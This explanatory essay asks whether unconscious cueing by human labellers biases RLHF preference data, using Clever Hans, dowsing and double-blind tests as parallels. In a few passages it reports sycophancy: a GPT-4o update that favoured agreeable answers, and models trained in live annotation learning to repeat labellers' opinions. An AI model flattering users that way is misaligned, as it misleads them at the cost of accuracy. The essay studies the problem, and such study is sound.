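# Unconscious cueing in human ratings of AI outputs, and whether blind tests protect RLHF preference data

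## Preference data, labellers and the worry about unconscious cues

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models to give answers that people rate highly. The ratings come from labellers (also called raters or annotators), who read a model's answers and record which one they prefer. Developers call these recorded choices preference data. Much of the tone and manner of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude comes from this kind of training.

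People often pick up cues that nobody meant to give. Dowsers, who search for water or buried objects with a forked stick or a pair of rods, move the rods themselves without noticing. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in Berlin in the early 1900s, was responding to unintentional cues in his questioners' posture. Both the dowsers and Hans failed once experimenters kept the answer from the people involved. A labeller comparing two chatbot answers also makes a judgment that is hard to check, often for a company that hopes its newer model will win. Expectations might therefore influence preference data in a similar way, and the blind tests that exposed dowsing might help prevent this.

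### From a choice to a score

A preference label records a choice between two answers to the same prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) contrasts two replies to a question about sleeping better. One is a single sentence of plain advice, and the other is a formatted plan with headings, numbered steps and a closing rule of thumb. A labeller has to pick one, though it isn't obvious which is better. The label only ranks the two answers against each other, so it doesn't show whether both are right or both are wrong.

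Many teams also ask labellers how strong their preference is. A common scale has five points, from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used eight points, which rules out ties. Training usually discards the strength and keeps only which answer was preferred. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) lists other forms of feedback, including a yes-or-no verdict on a single answer and free-text comments on how the model could improve.

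*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators see the character's description, the conversation so far and the latest response or responses. Some read finished conversations and judge the end, while others chat with the character live and judge every turn. They rank pairs of responses by how engaging they are, flag unjustified refusals, and sometimes rewrite bad responses.

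Training needs far more judgments than people can supply, so developers fit a reward model to the labels. This is usually a language model with a small extra component that turns a prompt and an answer into one number, the score. The standard version rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons, which links the scores of two answers to the chance that a labeller prefers the first:

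P(A chosen over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores and exp is the exponential function. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding five to both doesn't change it, and equal scores give 50%.

Fitting works back from choices to scores. For each recorded pair, the computer calculates the probability the formula gives to the labeller's choice, then adjusts the reward model to raise that probability. Formally, it minimises the average of -log P(chosen over rejected) across the dataset.

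If the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5, the gap is 1. The formula then gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 labellers in 100 will choose A. A label in favour of A adds 0.31 to the loss and a label in favour of B adds 1.31, so in training, the less likely label changes the model more. Conversely, if 73 labellers in 100 choose A and there is no other data, the best-fitting gap is about 1. If something unrelated to the quality of the answers leads 15 more of them to choose A, making 88 in total, the best-fitting gap roughly doubles, to 2.

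The formula does not include a labeller's reasons for choosing an answer. In the last step of RLHF, the chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chat model towards the answers that scored well. Random labelling errors do limited harm because they shrink the gap between answers' scores without, on average, reversing it. But if many labellers share a bias, collecting more labels only makes the reward model reproduce it more consistently.

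### What else feeds training

Paid labellers are one source of feedback among several, and probably not the largest by volume. A language model can compare outputs instead. Lambert estimates that one human preference label in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a judgment by a strong model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb for choosing between them is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback has little noise and more bias. An unconscious cue would undermine the claim about human data, because a shared expectation is a bias even if each labeller is also noisy.

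For mathematics, code and some instruction-following tasks, developers can often do without human judgment. A program compares the final answer with a key, runs the tests, or checks that every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g. The key can still contain mistakes, but expectations about which model should do well don't affect the program's check.

Ordinary users supply a third stream of preference data. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses the heart emoji that chatbot users can attach to a response as a training signal, on the grounds that hearts are plentiful enough at scale, easy to interpret and correlated with long-term satisfaction. Nie and colleagues at Meta were warier of user signals, which they found noisy even after heavy filtering. They kept annotators' preferences as the main reward and used only two user signals, continued chatting and thumbs-up reactions,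 to select training examples.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that the company had to withdraw within days. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what pleases the user or matches their views, at the cost of accuracy. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers. Users are not blind judges, because they know which product they are using and what they were hoping to hear.

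The worry about labellers still applies to frontier models, because at least some developers still collect human preference labels, though how much the models depend on them is not public. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it still engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists user interactions from ChatGPT and Codex, AI-generated data, and data created by OpenAI and its vendors, but does not list preference labels separately. Lambert reports that the leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though academic work often finds that synthetic preferences perform about as well.

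### Terms from psychology

An ideomotor action is a small movement that a person makes without noticing, caused by an idea or expectation. The physiologist William Carpenter coined the term in the nineteenth century. These actions are the usual explanation for why a dowser's rods move.

The Clever Hans effect occurs when someone or something succeeds at a task by reading people's unintended cues instead of doing the task. It is named after a horse that, as the psychologist Oskar Pfungst worked out, was reading such cues.

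An expectancy effect, which is broader than either, is a change in a result caused by what the experimenter or judge expects. It can happen without any movement or a second person in the room. For example, a teacher might mark a muddled paragraph generously because a star pupil wrote it.

Blinding means withholding information that could bias someone's judgment. In a single-blind test, the judge lacks that information but the people running the test may have it. A double-blind test also withholds it from everyone who deals with the judge, because people who know the answer can give it away without meaning to, as Hans's questioners did. Hiding the model's name from the labeller makes a preference comparison single-blind. The comparison is double-blind if the people who brief the labellers, answer their questions and check their work also don't know which model wrote which response.

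### Where a cue could come from

Suppose labellers compare the same two answers to the same prompt under conditions that differ only in something that should not affect their choice, such as which answer they believe came from the newer model. If the share who choose answer A differs between conditions, their expectations have influenced the labels. Labellers who don't notice the effect can't correct for it, so asking them to be fair is probably a weak remedy.

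Unconscious cueing differs from following instructions. A labeller who prefers short answers because the guidelines ask for them is doing the job. The problem arises when a labeller picks up on which answer is supposed to win, or favours a quality that nobody meant to ask for. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, and Lambert lists whether professional crowd-workers follow the preferences they are given or their own values as one of the field's open questions.

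"Raters" and "labellers" are usually the same people, so it makes little sense to ask whether one group cues the other. The cue has to come from somewhere else:

1. The researchers who write the instructions and check the work. In the typical contract that Lambert describes, labels arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks. The first weeks go on calibration, and the buyer expects to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones. Each round of corrections can convey what the buyer wants, including things that the written guidelines leave out.
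2. The interface. It puts one answer first or on the left, it may highlight some of the text, and it sets the speed at which a reply appears. Lambert notes that people can take a model for less intelligent when it replies too fast, and that the effect of small interface changes is not well studied.
3. A source label, meaning a statement about who or what wrote an answer. Nie and colleagues do not include one in their list of what Meta's annotators see. When ChatGPT asks a user to pick between two responses, as in an example that Lodoen and Orchard reproduce, the user knows that both come from ChatGPT.
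4. The answer itself. Length, formatting and a confident tone can all suggest quality, and a familiar style can suggest which model wrote the text. Meta's team screened its pairs for differences in length and in the number of emojis, so that the reward model would not come to depend on such surface features.

None of these routes depends on body language or involuntary movement. A labeller who works remotely and reads text on a screen cannot see a researcher lean forward or relax, and clicking a button is deliberate, unlike the dip of a dowsing rod. The parallel with dowsing is therefore limited to the effect of expectation. It is also looser because many preference labels have no right answer, whereas a tester can fix the right answer for a dowser in advance by burying the pipe. Without a right answer, a shift in the labels shows that a cue had an effect but not which set of labels was better.

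Live annotation comes closer to Clever Hans, with the model in the horse's place. A labeller who chats with a model and then grades its replies has often revealed their opinion while chatting. A model that repeats that opinion may earn a good grade, much as the horse earned his reward by watching the questioner. Lambert mentions a question, inspired by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, about whether the person who writes the prompt should also judge the answers. Splitting the two jobs would remove that cue, but it would make long conversations impractical because each new turn would have to wait for someone else's choice.

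Nobody seems to have published an experiment that runs a dowsing-style protocol on an RLHF pipeline, with the right answers fixed in advance and hidden from the labellers and everyone who deals with them. Researchers have separately studied dowsers under blind conditions, people rating the same text with and without a source label, and reward models trained on skewed preferences. Any estimate of what blinding would do for preference data has to combine those results, so it is less certain than a direct test would be.

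## How people move rods and cue a horse without knowing it

Dowsers tilt the rod themselves without noticing, and mistake the tilt for a sign of something underground. Clever Hans's questioners moved their heads, also without noticing, and the horse used the movement to decide when to stop tapping. Hans had a reason to learn this cue because he got a piece of carrot or bread for a right answer.

### Moving an instrument and crediting an outside force

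Carpenter offered a physiological explanation of the divining rod in a March 1852 lecture at the Royal Institution in London, *On the influence of suggestion in modifying and directing muscular movement*. He started from reflexes such as breathing, which needs no sensation, and blinking at a flash of light, which needs a sensation but no thought. He argued that ideas could act on the muscles in much the same way. Normally a sensation leads to an idea, the idea leads to feelings and reasoning, and the will decides what to do. But when a person is absorbed in something and the will is not in charge, the idea can lead directly to movement. A person using a divining rod, or hanging a weight from a finger, expects a certain result, and the expectation prompts the movement that produces it.

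An unnoticed twitch of the wrist would not impress anyone by itself. The instrument makes it visible:

- A dowser bends a forked stick outwards so that it is under tension, and a slight turn of the wrists makes it flip.
- A pendulum builds up a wide swing from tiny finger movements, provided they come at close to its natural rate, much as small pushes build up on a playground swing.
- A planchette, the little wheeled board that people rest their fingers on at a séance, rolls at a light touch, and with several hands on it nobody can tell who is pushing.

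In each case the person sees a large movement but feels no effort, so an outside cause seems the natural explanation. The French chemist Michel Chevreul attributed the motion of both the pendulum and the rod to muscle movements that begin with autosuggestion (Spitz and Marcuard, 2001).

The physicist Michael Faraday tested the idea on table-turning, a craze in which people sat with their hands on a table and waited for it to move. Believers credited electricity, magnetism, the rotation of the earth or the devil. Faraday described his tests in a letter to the editor of *The Times* (1853). He first laid a bundle of glass, clay, tinfoil, wood, sandpaper and other materials under a sitter's hand. The table still turned, so nobody could later object that an apparatus made of those materials had blocked the force.

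He then built a device to test whether the table moved the hands or the hands moved the table. The sitter's hands rested on a piece of cardboard that could slide over the table top. A light lever pivoted on the table, with its short arm pinned to the cardboard and its long arm as a pointer. If the table moved left on its own, it carried the pivot along and the pointer went left. If the hands pushed the cardboard left while the table stood still, the pointer went right.

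The pointer stayed steady when the sitters could see it but wavered when they could not, although they believed they were pressing straight down. The Spectator reported in July 1853 that with the pointer out of sight, the sitters' hands moved before the table did. Faraday thought the long wait helped keep them from noticing, because their fingers went stiff and numb and they could not feel the sideways push growing.

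Once the pointer showed the sitters what their hands were doing, the table stopped turning, even though they kept earnestly wishing it to move until they were worn out. Faraday anticipated the objection that the card might move first and drag the hands after it. He replied that the card could be as thin as a sheet of paper, or in principle just the skin of the fingers, so if the objection were right, a person holding their fingers out in the air should be pulled around the room.

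Facilitated communication is a more recent and much more harmful case. A facilitator holds the hand, wrist or elbow of someone who cannot speak, often an autistic person, while that person points to letters or types. The method spread from Australia to the United States in the late 1980s, and people whom nobody had thought able to write seemed to produce fluent messages. But when researchers showed the disabled person an object that the facilitator could not see and asked what it was, the typed answers were consistently wrong, even when the question was simple. Facilitators also produced coherent messages while the person looked away from the letters or had their eyes shut. The facilitators had been writing the messages themselves, most of them apparently without knowing it.

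Some of the messages accused family members of abuse. In 1994 the American Psychological Association passed a resolution against using such messages to confirm or deny abuse allegations. Janyce Boynton, a facilitator who rejected the method after taking part in a blind test, later explained that she was trained on the assumption that it worked. While facilitating, she was also talking, asking questions and watching the other person's eyes, and she lost track of what her hand was doing.

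The facilitators composed sentences and attributed them to the people they were helping, so an expectation can evidently shape complex output as well as small movements like the tilt of a rod. Faraday's sitters could check themselves by looking at a pointer, but facilitators had no comparable check until someone ran a test in which only the person being helped knew the answer.

### Hans could answer only if his questioner could

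Hans's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was a retired mathematics teacher who spent years teaching the horse as he would a child. Hans tapped out numbers with his hoof and moved his head to signal words such as "yes", "no", "up" and "down". In September 1904, a group of thirteen men, including a circus manager, watched him and found no tricks. They also ruled out unintentional signals of any kind then known. Carl Stumpf, a psychologist in the group, then started a longer investigation and put his co-worker Oskar Pfungst in charge of the experiments.

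In the main test in *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911), Pfungst alternated between asking Hans questions that the questioner could answer and questions that nobody present could answer. Because he alternated them, a tired horse or a strange setting could not explain why Hans failed when nobody knew the answer.

When Hans had to tap the number on a card, he was right in 98% of 42 trials if the questioner had seen the card and in 8% of 49 if the questioner had not. In one series, von Osten held up an 8 without looking at it, and Hans tapped 14. After von Osten looked at it, Hans tapped 8. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the men told each other their numbers and asked again, he got 29 of 31 right.

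Hans sometimes answered correctly even when the questioner did not know the answer. When Pfungst asked him on which day of the week various dates fell, 4 of the 14 answers were right. The horse's keeper was standing by and happened to know those four. Hans failed when Pfungst moved on to more distant dates, which the keeper could not work out. Pfungst concluded that nobody present during such a test should know the answer, which is the double-blind rule.

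An investigator can easily break that rule without realising it, as happened with Hans's successors. *The Elberfeld Horses* (Vezzani, 2013) describes how Karl Krall, a jeweller who inherited Hans, taught other horses to tap out square roots. The writer Maurice Maeterlinck, apparently alone with the horses, set out cards without looking at them and still got correct sums. In 1913 a Danish conjurer named Faustinus found that one horse, Muhamed, answered correctly only when it could perceive the groom, who could signal from outside the stable with a slight shake of the head. That could explain Maeterlinck's result. A test that controls only the questioner would miss both this groom's cheating and the unintended cues of Hans's keeper.

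### Finding the cue, and nearly missing it

Von Osten believed that Hans could hear the faint sounds of inner speech. Hans answered wrongly in 95% of the 20 trials in which von Osten thought he had blocked the sound, for example by closing his nose and mouth, and in none of the 28 trials in which he thought the sound could get through. Pfungst repeated the trials and found that Hans often succeeded when the sound was supposedly blocked, and did just as well when Pfungst did not say the question to himself at all. Pfungst attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion. Von Osten held the theory and also gave the cues, so his expectations produced the data that he took as proof.

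Pfungst then tested whether Hans relied on sight, which meant blocking the horse's view of the questioner. Von Osten doubted that Hans would put up with proper blinders and proposed gentler measures. He held a slate in front of his own face, then fastened a kind of bolster to the side of the horse's head, but neither gave a clear result. He finally agreed to blinders, but they were small and stuck out at an angle because he had cut the straps. Hans, who was always straining to see the questioner, could sometimes peer over the edge, so Pfungst sorted the trials into those where the horse had seen the questioner, those where he had not, and those where nobody could tell. Pfungst later did the same with large blinders, 15 centimetres square.

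| | Questioner seen | Undecided | Questioner not seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small blinders | 82% right (44 trials) | 72% right (39 trials) | 24% right (25 trials) |
| Large blinders | 89% right (56 trials) | 18% right (11 trials) | 6% right (35 trials) |

Von Osten counted the undecided trials with the small blinders as trials in which Hans could not see, which supports the wrong conclusion rather than just making the result less clear. On that count, Hans gave about 34 right answers out of 64, or 53%, which would suggest that he did not need to see anybody. The same count for the large blinders gives about 4 out of 46. Several observers had already been misled in this way, and a Berlin newspaper told its readers that Hans still answered correctly in blinders. Even the 24% is probably too high, because the observers could have missed a few glimpses.

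By then Pfungst had spotted the cue while watching von Osten. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans started tapping. When the taps reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up a little, and Hans drew his foot back. The questioner then straightened up completely. Von Osten's cues were easy to miss because they were smaller than anyone else's and he was a restless man who paced and fidgeted.

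Two observers with stopwatches, one watching the man and the other the horse, checked which moved first. For Pfungst and for Schillings, another regular questioner, the questioner's head nearly always moved first, and the horse followed roughly 0.3 seconds later. In some early series with von Osten, however, the observers recorded the horse moving first about as often as the man, or more often, and the expected order became clearer only after practice.

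Pfungst got better evidence by making the movements on purpose. Hans did nothing while Pfungst stood upright, whatever he was asked, but began tapping in 29 of 30 trials when Pfungst just lowered his head, whether or not anyone had asked a question. When Pfungst asked for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20. The signal worked reliably at up to three and a half metres and not at all beyond four and a half.

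Hans was often off by one and did worse with large numbers, as a child might, which had helped persuade people that he could count. Pfungst traced both patterns to the questioner, whose attention lapsed slightly early or late, or gave out during a long count.

### What the questioner was doing

Pfungst had given the cues himself before he knew what they were. In his first session he thought of five small numbers, and Hans got one right and overshot three others by a single tap. Pfungst attributed this to chance. Later, after he had learned to give the cues deliberately, he could still give them unintentionally by concentrating on a number and not thinking about his head movements. When asked how many angles a hexagon has, Hans answered 6, then 2, then 27, depending on which number Pfungst had in mind.

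To cue Hans correctly, Pfungst had to follow the count and want the horse to reach the right total, not just picture the number. His head and neck stayed tense until the last tap, when the tension released with a jerk of the head. If he concentrated too little, Hans tapped too many times, and if he concentrated very hard, the tension sometimes released one tap early. Carpenter had tied involuntary movement to states in which the will lapses, such as reverie and sleepwalking, but Pfungst was wide awake and trying so hard that he had severe headaches in the first days.

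To find out whether other people did the same, Pfungst took the horse's place. In the laboratory in Berlin, 25 people, some of them children of five and six, stood beside him one at a time and thought of a number. He tapped with his right hand until he believed he saw a signal to stop. All but two made the same kind of involuntary movement, usually of less than a millimetre. They knew he was watching them, but none worked out what he was watching for. In another set of tests, 12 people thought of words such as "up", "left" or "yes", and he named the right one in 73% of 350 trials by watching their heads and eyes.

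Pfungst could also teach the other person which cues to give him without that person noticing. He gave one woman four abstract German words to think of, including those for "form" and "number", and answered each with a particular arm movement, which he did not explain. She soon began to make tiny matching head movements, and noticed only a few of the larger ones. From these movements, Pfungst correctly guessed 10 of the first 20 words, 8 of the next 10 and 19 of the last 20, where chance would give about one in four.

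Knowing about the effect did little to stop it. The people Pfungst told about their movements found them very difficult to suppress, and some found it almost impossible. But Faraday's sitters stopped pushing as soon as they could see the pointer. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but seeing their own movements as they make them seems to help people far more than a warning does.

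### How a horse learns a signal that nobody teaches

Pfungst could not watch Hans's early lessons, so his account of them is a reconstruction. Von Osten set out wooden pins, said the number words, stood beside the horse and told him to tap. When Hans reached the right number, von Osten straightened without knowing it. Sometimes this startled Hans into stopping, and then he got a carrot. The pins, the counting frame and the spoken words kept changing and meant nothing to the horse, so von Osten's movement was the only thing that always came just before the reward.

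As Hans improved, von Osten grew less tense and his movements shrank, so the horse had to attend to smaller and smaller ones. This would explain how the pair came to use a signal that a circus manager could not see. The blinder tests offer some support for this explanation. They upset Hans's performance, and when the horse needed retraining afterwards, von Osten's movements became larger again.

Pfungst would not call this training, because a trainer chooses a signal and teaches it to the animal, and von Osten believed he was teaching arithmetic. Pfungst compared von Osten's mistake to that of people who use divining rods. When people's own unnoticed movements produce a result, they tend to look for an outside cause. If the result seems intelligent, they look for an outside intelligence, which von Osten believed he had found in his horse.

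### Detection dogs and their handlers

The best-known modern test of the same idea used dogs trained to find drugs or explosives. In 2011 Lisa Lit and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, asked handlers to search rooms that contained neither. In some rooms, handlers were told that a piece of paper marked the scent. Some rooms also had sausages and tennis balls, hidden without the handlers' knowledge to attract the dogs. All 225 alerts were therefore false. Anita Oberbauer, the senior author, told UC Davis Health (2011) that dogs are very good at reading subtle cues and that handlers need to allow for it.

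Drug Policy Facts' *Drug Detection Dogs* reproduces a passage in which Lit and colleagues say that the total number of alerts did not differ between conditions. But handlers reported more alerts at the paper markers than at the sausages and tennis balls, so the false belief affected the location of alerts more clearly than their number.

A handler can steer a dog in many ways. *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* (2020) mentions walking faster past places the handler expects to be empty and lingering where a target is likely. Taking the dog off the lead reduces these cues but doesn't remove them.

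However, the dogs may not have been cued at all, because the handler calls the alert in these searches. Handlers interviewed for *Insights from the field* explained that a dog's response can be subtle or ambiguous, so they have to judge what it means. A handler who believes there is scent by the paper might read an ordinary sniff as an alert. In *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020) point out that Lit's team did not directly observe the dogs' behavior. The study therefore can't show whether the dogs followed their handlers, as Hans did, or the handlers misread the dogs. DeChant and her colleagues also object that Lit's team deceived the handlers, whereas a handler on a real search is usually just unsure.

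DeChant and colleagues tested 20 professional and 39 sport dog teams in three search areas, the last of which was empty. They told half the handlers there were exactly two targets and told the others nothing. The two groups gave similar numbers of false alerts, but uninformed sport handlers spent about 69 seconds longer in the empty area, and their dogs looked back at them more often. In another experiment, accuracy was about the same whether the judge, who knew where the target was, watched the search or faced the wall.

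This is weaker evidence against handler influence than it sounds. When the researchers later asked the handlers how strongly they had expected a target in the third area, the two groups did not differ. If the information did not change the handlers' expectations, the experiment could hardly show the effect of changing them. With the two groups combined, 40% of professional teams and 51% of sport teams also gave a false alert in the empty area. Having a judge in the room who knows the answer, even one facing the wall, falls short of the rule Pfungst drew from the keeper.

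Working handlers also object that a dog may smell real traces of a drug that is no longer there, as one police officer said in a 2017 radio report carried by WSIU. Lingering scent is a serious problem for counts of false alerts at roadside stops, but it does not explain why alerts in Lit's study clustered around pieces of paper.

### Where the labeller and the model fit

A labeller who judges two answers alone is most like the table-turner. The same person holds the expectation and makes the response, then takes the result as a fact about the answers. A close comparison can act like the unstable instrument, because a small push matters most when the answers are nearly equal. Suppose that believing an answer comes from the newer model adds 0.4 points to its score in the Bradley-Terry formula. Between two equally good answers, that raises its chance of winning from 50% to 60%. If the answer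 is already 3 points ahead, its chance rises only from 95% to 97%. The labeller also has no pointer to look at, since a single choice doesn't show whether an expectation decided it.

A model trained on that labeller's approval is more like Hans. Training strengthens whatever behaviour tends to come before a reward, as carrots did for Hans, whether or not anyone meant to teach it. The model resembles Hans more in how it learns than in how it performs, because a model that writes its answer before the labeller reads it cannot react to the labeller's cues. In live annotation, however, the labeller's messages can reveal the answer they want, and a model that learns to supply it has become sycophantic.

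## How dowsing is tested under double-blind conditions

A dowsing test compares what dowsers find when they know where the target is with what they find when nobody near them knows. Sandia National Laboratories' *Double-blind evaluation of the DKL LifeGuard Model 2* (1998) applied this method to a modern instrument, a small box that swung freely from a handle. Its manufacturer claimed it could detect living people through any material. The testers set five large packing crates in a row, and a person hid in one. The operator, a senior manager at the manufacturer, scanned the crates from 50 feet away. He chose the right crate in all 10 trials when he had seen the person enter, and in 6 of 25 trials when he had not. Guessing would give 5 correct choices out of 25 on average.

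The LifeGuard contained some electronics, but someone still had to hold it and read its swing, so the holder's expectations could move it as they move a forked stick. The National Institute of Justice's *Double Blind Field Evaluation of the MOLE Programmable Detection System* covers an explosives detector that also depended on its user's interpretation. Wrongly trusting such devices can lead to deaths. The McGill Office for Science and Society's *Dowsing* says that BBC Newsnight reported in 2010 on deaths linked to a bomb detector that Britain had exported to Iraq and other countries. One of these wands was a metal rod on an empty plastic handle.

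### What each part of the test rules out

The ten open trials let the operator confirm that the device worked in that place and with those crates. A dowser who has agreed that the conditions are fair can't easily blame them later. The LifeGuard's operator still did, saying that the sharp edges of the crates had distorted the field. But the edges had caused him no trouble when he knew the answer, and the company had claimed in its literature that the device had "no known countermeasures". The open trials also provide a comparison for the blind ones, but a weaker one than Pfungst's alternating questions, because Sandia ran all the open trials first and the operator might have tired by the time the blind trials began.

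Random placement keeps the dowser from working out the answer by ordinary means. When people choose hiding places themselves, they tend to avoid using the same spot twice. Guessers do too, so they can beat chance without detecting anything. Outdoors, dowsers can also find clues in the ground. George Agogino, an archaeologist whose letter appears in Skeptical Inquirer's *Evaluating the Munich Dowsing Experiments* (1999), had watched dowsers find buried artefacts and thought that an experienced archaeologist could do the same without a rod. A slight dip can mark a fire pit, and a strip of different vegetation can mark a wall. Agogino suggested that some dowsers respond to such signs without realising it, in which case their skill would be real but would not come from the rod.

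Someone has to know where the target is, but that person must have no way to tell the dowser. At Sandia National Laboratories, a set-up manager followed a sealed, randomly generated schedule to send a person to hide in a crate. Neither the operator nor the three investigators knew the answers until all the tests were over. It is safest if the person who knows the location never meets the dowser, which rules out both deliberate signals and unconscious cues like those Hans got from his keeper.

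Fixing the number of trials in advance prevents a dowser from stopping while ahead. Someone who guesses between two options up to 50 times has about an 89% chance of having more hits than misses at some point, and could end the session then if free to stop at any time.

Dowsers also object that a buried pipe is a poor model of water in rock. A professional dowser who commented on SkeptVet's *Dowsing and Homeopathy* argued that nobody can extrapolate from one to the other, and said that 99% of the wells drilled on his recommendation were in production. That figure means little unless we know how often other holes in the same area strike water. According to a US Geological Survey pamphlet quoted in Norton's *Dowsing* (2020), it is hard to drill without finding water in a wet region with favourable geology. The commenter proposed a sensible control, drilling a second hole a yard away where the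 dowser says there is no water. Dowsers failed the tests with buried targets that Norton describes. In 1925 an oil company buried water, oil and empty barrels, and its dowsers could not tell where they were. In 1980 the magician James Randi asked Australian dowsers which of ten buried pipes had water running through it. They were confident but scored at chance.

### Setting the pass mark

Before a dowsing test, both sides agree on a pass mark, the score that will count as success. ECSO's *Psi-Tests in Germany* describes a dowser who said he could tell whether an electric cable was plugged in. German sceptics gave him 50 cables, some plugged in at random, and the pass mark was 40 correct answers. He got 26 right.

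The probability of passing by luck is the share of all possible outcomes in which at least 40 of the 50 answers are right. Each answer can be right or wrong, so there are 2^50 possible outcomes, or about 1,126 trillion, all equally likely for a pure guesser. The number of ways to get exactly k right is 50!/(k!(50 - k)!), where 50! means 50 × 49 × 48 and so on down to 1. For k = 40 that is about 10.3 billion, and adding the ways to get 41 through 50 brings the total to about 13.4 billion. Dividing that total by 2^50 gives a chance of about 1 in 84,000. A guesser will get 26 or more right about 44% of the time, so the dowser's score of 26 was ordinary.

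A strict pass mark reduces the chance that someone passes by luck, but it also makes people with a modest real ability more likely to fail. The figures below use the same formula to compare the German mark with a more lenient mark of 32, for different chances of a right answer on each trial.

| True rate of right answers | Chance of scoring 32 or more | Chance of scoring 40 or more |
|---|---|---|
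| 50% (guessing) | 3% | 0.001% |
| 70% | 86% | 8% |
| 80% | over 99% | 58% |
| 90% | over 99% | 99% |

Someone who could sense live cables 70% of the time would usually fail the German test. The test was fair if the dowser claimed to be nearly always right, but it would be a poor way to look for a small effect. A critique in Times Higher Education makes the same complaint about a test of a woman called Natasha, who claimed an unusual ability to diagnose people. She got four of seven cases right, which a guesser would manage about once in 78 attempts. Yet if she could diagnose half of all cases, a test with seven subjects had only an even chance of detecting her ability at the 1% level, and it would have needed at least 21 subjects for a 90% chance. The German sceptics have a reason to be strict, because they run their tests every year and about one guesser in 31 would pass if the pass mark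 were 32.

### Six homeopaths and 156 pairs of bottles

In the dowsing experiment most like preference labelling, people chose between two bottles. For *Can homeopaths detect homeopathic medicines by dowsing?* (2002), McCarney, Fisher and colleagues recruited six homeopaths who used dowsing in their practice. Each received 26 pairs of unlabelled bottles. One bottle in each pair held a homeopathic preparation of the plant Bryonia, and the other a placebo made in the same way from distilled water. They also got a labelled pair to practise on, as an open trial.

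Before the study, the dowsers worried that the pressure of an experiment would interfere with their sense, so the researchers posted them the packs to use in their own time. This also meant that no experimenter was in the room to cue them.

The dowsers chose correctly in 48.1% of the 156 pairs (95% confidence interval 40.2% to 56.0%). They reported high confidence in 99 of their choices and got 45.0% of those right. They got a little over half of the other 57 right, so they were no more accurate when they felt confident.

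Individual scores ranged from 9 to 16 right out of 26 (34.6% to 61.5%). If six people guess, the chance that at least one of them gets 16 or more right is about two in three, so the top score is consistent with guessing. The interval assumes that the 156 choices were independent, which is doubtful because each person made 26 of them. McCarney and colleagues acknowledged this but thought a more suitable analysis was unlikely to change the result.

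The failure is limited evidence about dowsing, because there may have been nothing to detect. The Bryonia was a "12C" preparation, diluted a hundredfold twelve times to one part in 10^24, so it was very unlikely to contain a single molecule of the plant. Even a perfect chemical sensor would probably have scored 50%. The trial does show that these six people could not tell the remedy from the placebo by dowsing, which is what they used dowsing for.

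In nearly two-thirds of the pairs, experienced practitioners felt sure of a difference between two bottles that were almost certainly the same. RLHF labellers who compare two equally good answers might feel just as sure, and on the strength-of-preference scales that many teams use, they would record that feeling as a strong preference.

The trial was also too small to exclude a slight effect. Its interval includes a true rate of 55%, and an 80% chance of detecting that rate at the usual 5% significance level would require about 780 pairs. An expectation that shifts labellers' choices from 50% to 55% would be equally easy to miss in a study this size.

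### The Munich barn

The largest test of dowsing took place in a two-storey barn near Munich in the late 1980s, funded by 400,000 Deutschmarks from the West German research ministry. On the ground floor, a wagon carrying a short water pipe could move along a 10-metre line. The dowser walked along a matching line on the floor above and marked the spot where the pipe seemed to be. A computer chose each pipe position at random, and the experimenter standing beside the dowser did not know it. A professional magician had inspected the building for ways to cheat. The McGill Office for Science and Society notes that the dowsers might have heard the water, but that would only have improved their scores.

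Forty-three dowsers completed 843 of these double-blind trials. The physicists who ran them announced in 1990 that they had proved dowsing was real. The physiologist Jim Enright re-examined the results in *Water dowsing* (1995). He found no persuasive evidence of a reproducible skill and attributed the outcome to chance.

The two sides were still arguing in 1999, when Betz conceded in *Dowsing Successful* that the hit rate was "exceedingly small" but reported a p-value of 0.0007 for all 843 trials combined. If the dowsers were only guessing, a result at least that favourable would turn up about once in 1,400 experiments. In a reply printed with Betz's article, Enright plotted every guess against the true position of the pipe. Successful dowsing would make the points cluster along the diagonal, and Enright thought that only wishful thinking could find such a pattern in the graph.

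Enright mainly objected that the researchers had designed their analysis after seeing the data. A p-value of 0.0007 is valid only if they would have run the same calculation whatever the results. Picking the best of five or six standard tests would rarely produce a 1-in-1,400 result by chance, since even 70 independent tries would do so only about 5% of the time. But researchers who can decide afterwards how close a guess must be to count as a hit, or which runs to examine, have far more than 70 options.

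Betz replied that Enright had found no error in the calculation and that other statistical methods also gave significant results. In one of these, a separate analysis, a researcher named Ertel reported a "reflection effect", in which some of the best dowsers placed the pipe near its mirror image, as far to one side of the middle as it really was to the other. Counting mirror images as a sign of skill gives every guess two places to succeed, which is legitimate if the rule is set before the trials. Ertel's analysis appeared in 1996, long after the trials had ended, so it could not resolve an objection about analyses chosen afterwards, whereas new trials with the calculation written down in advance could have.

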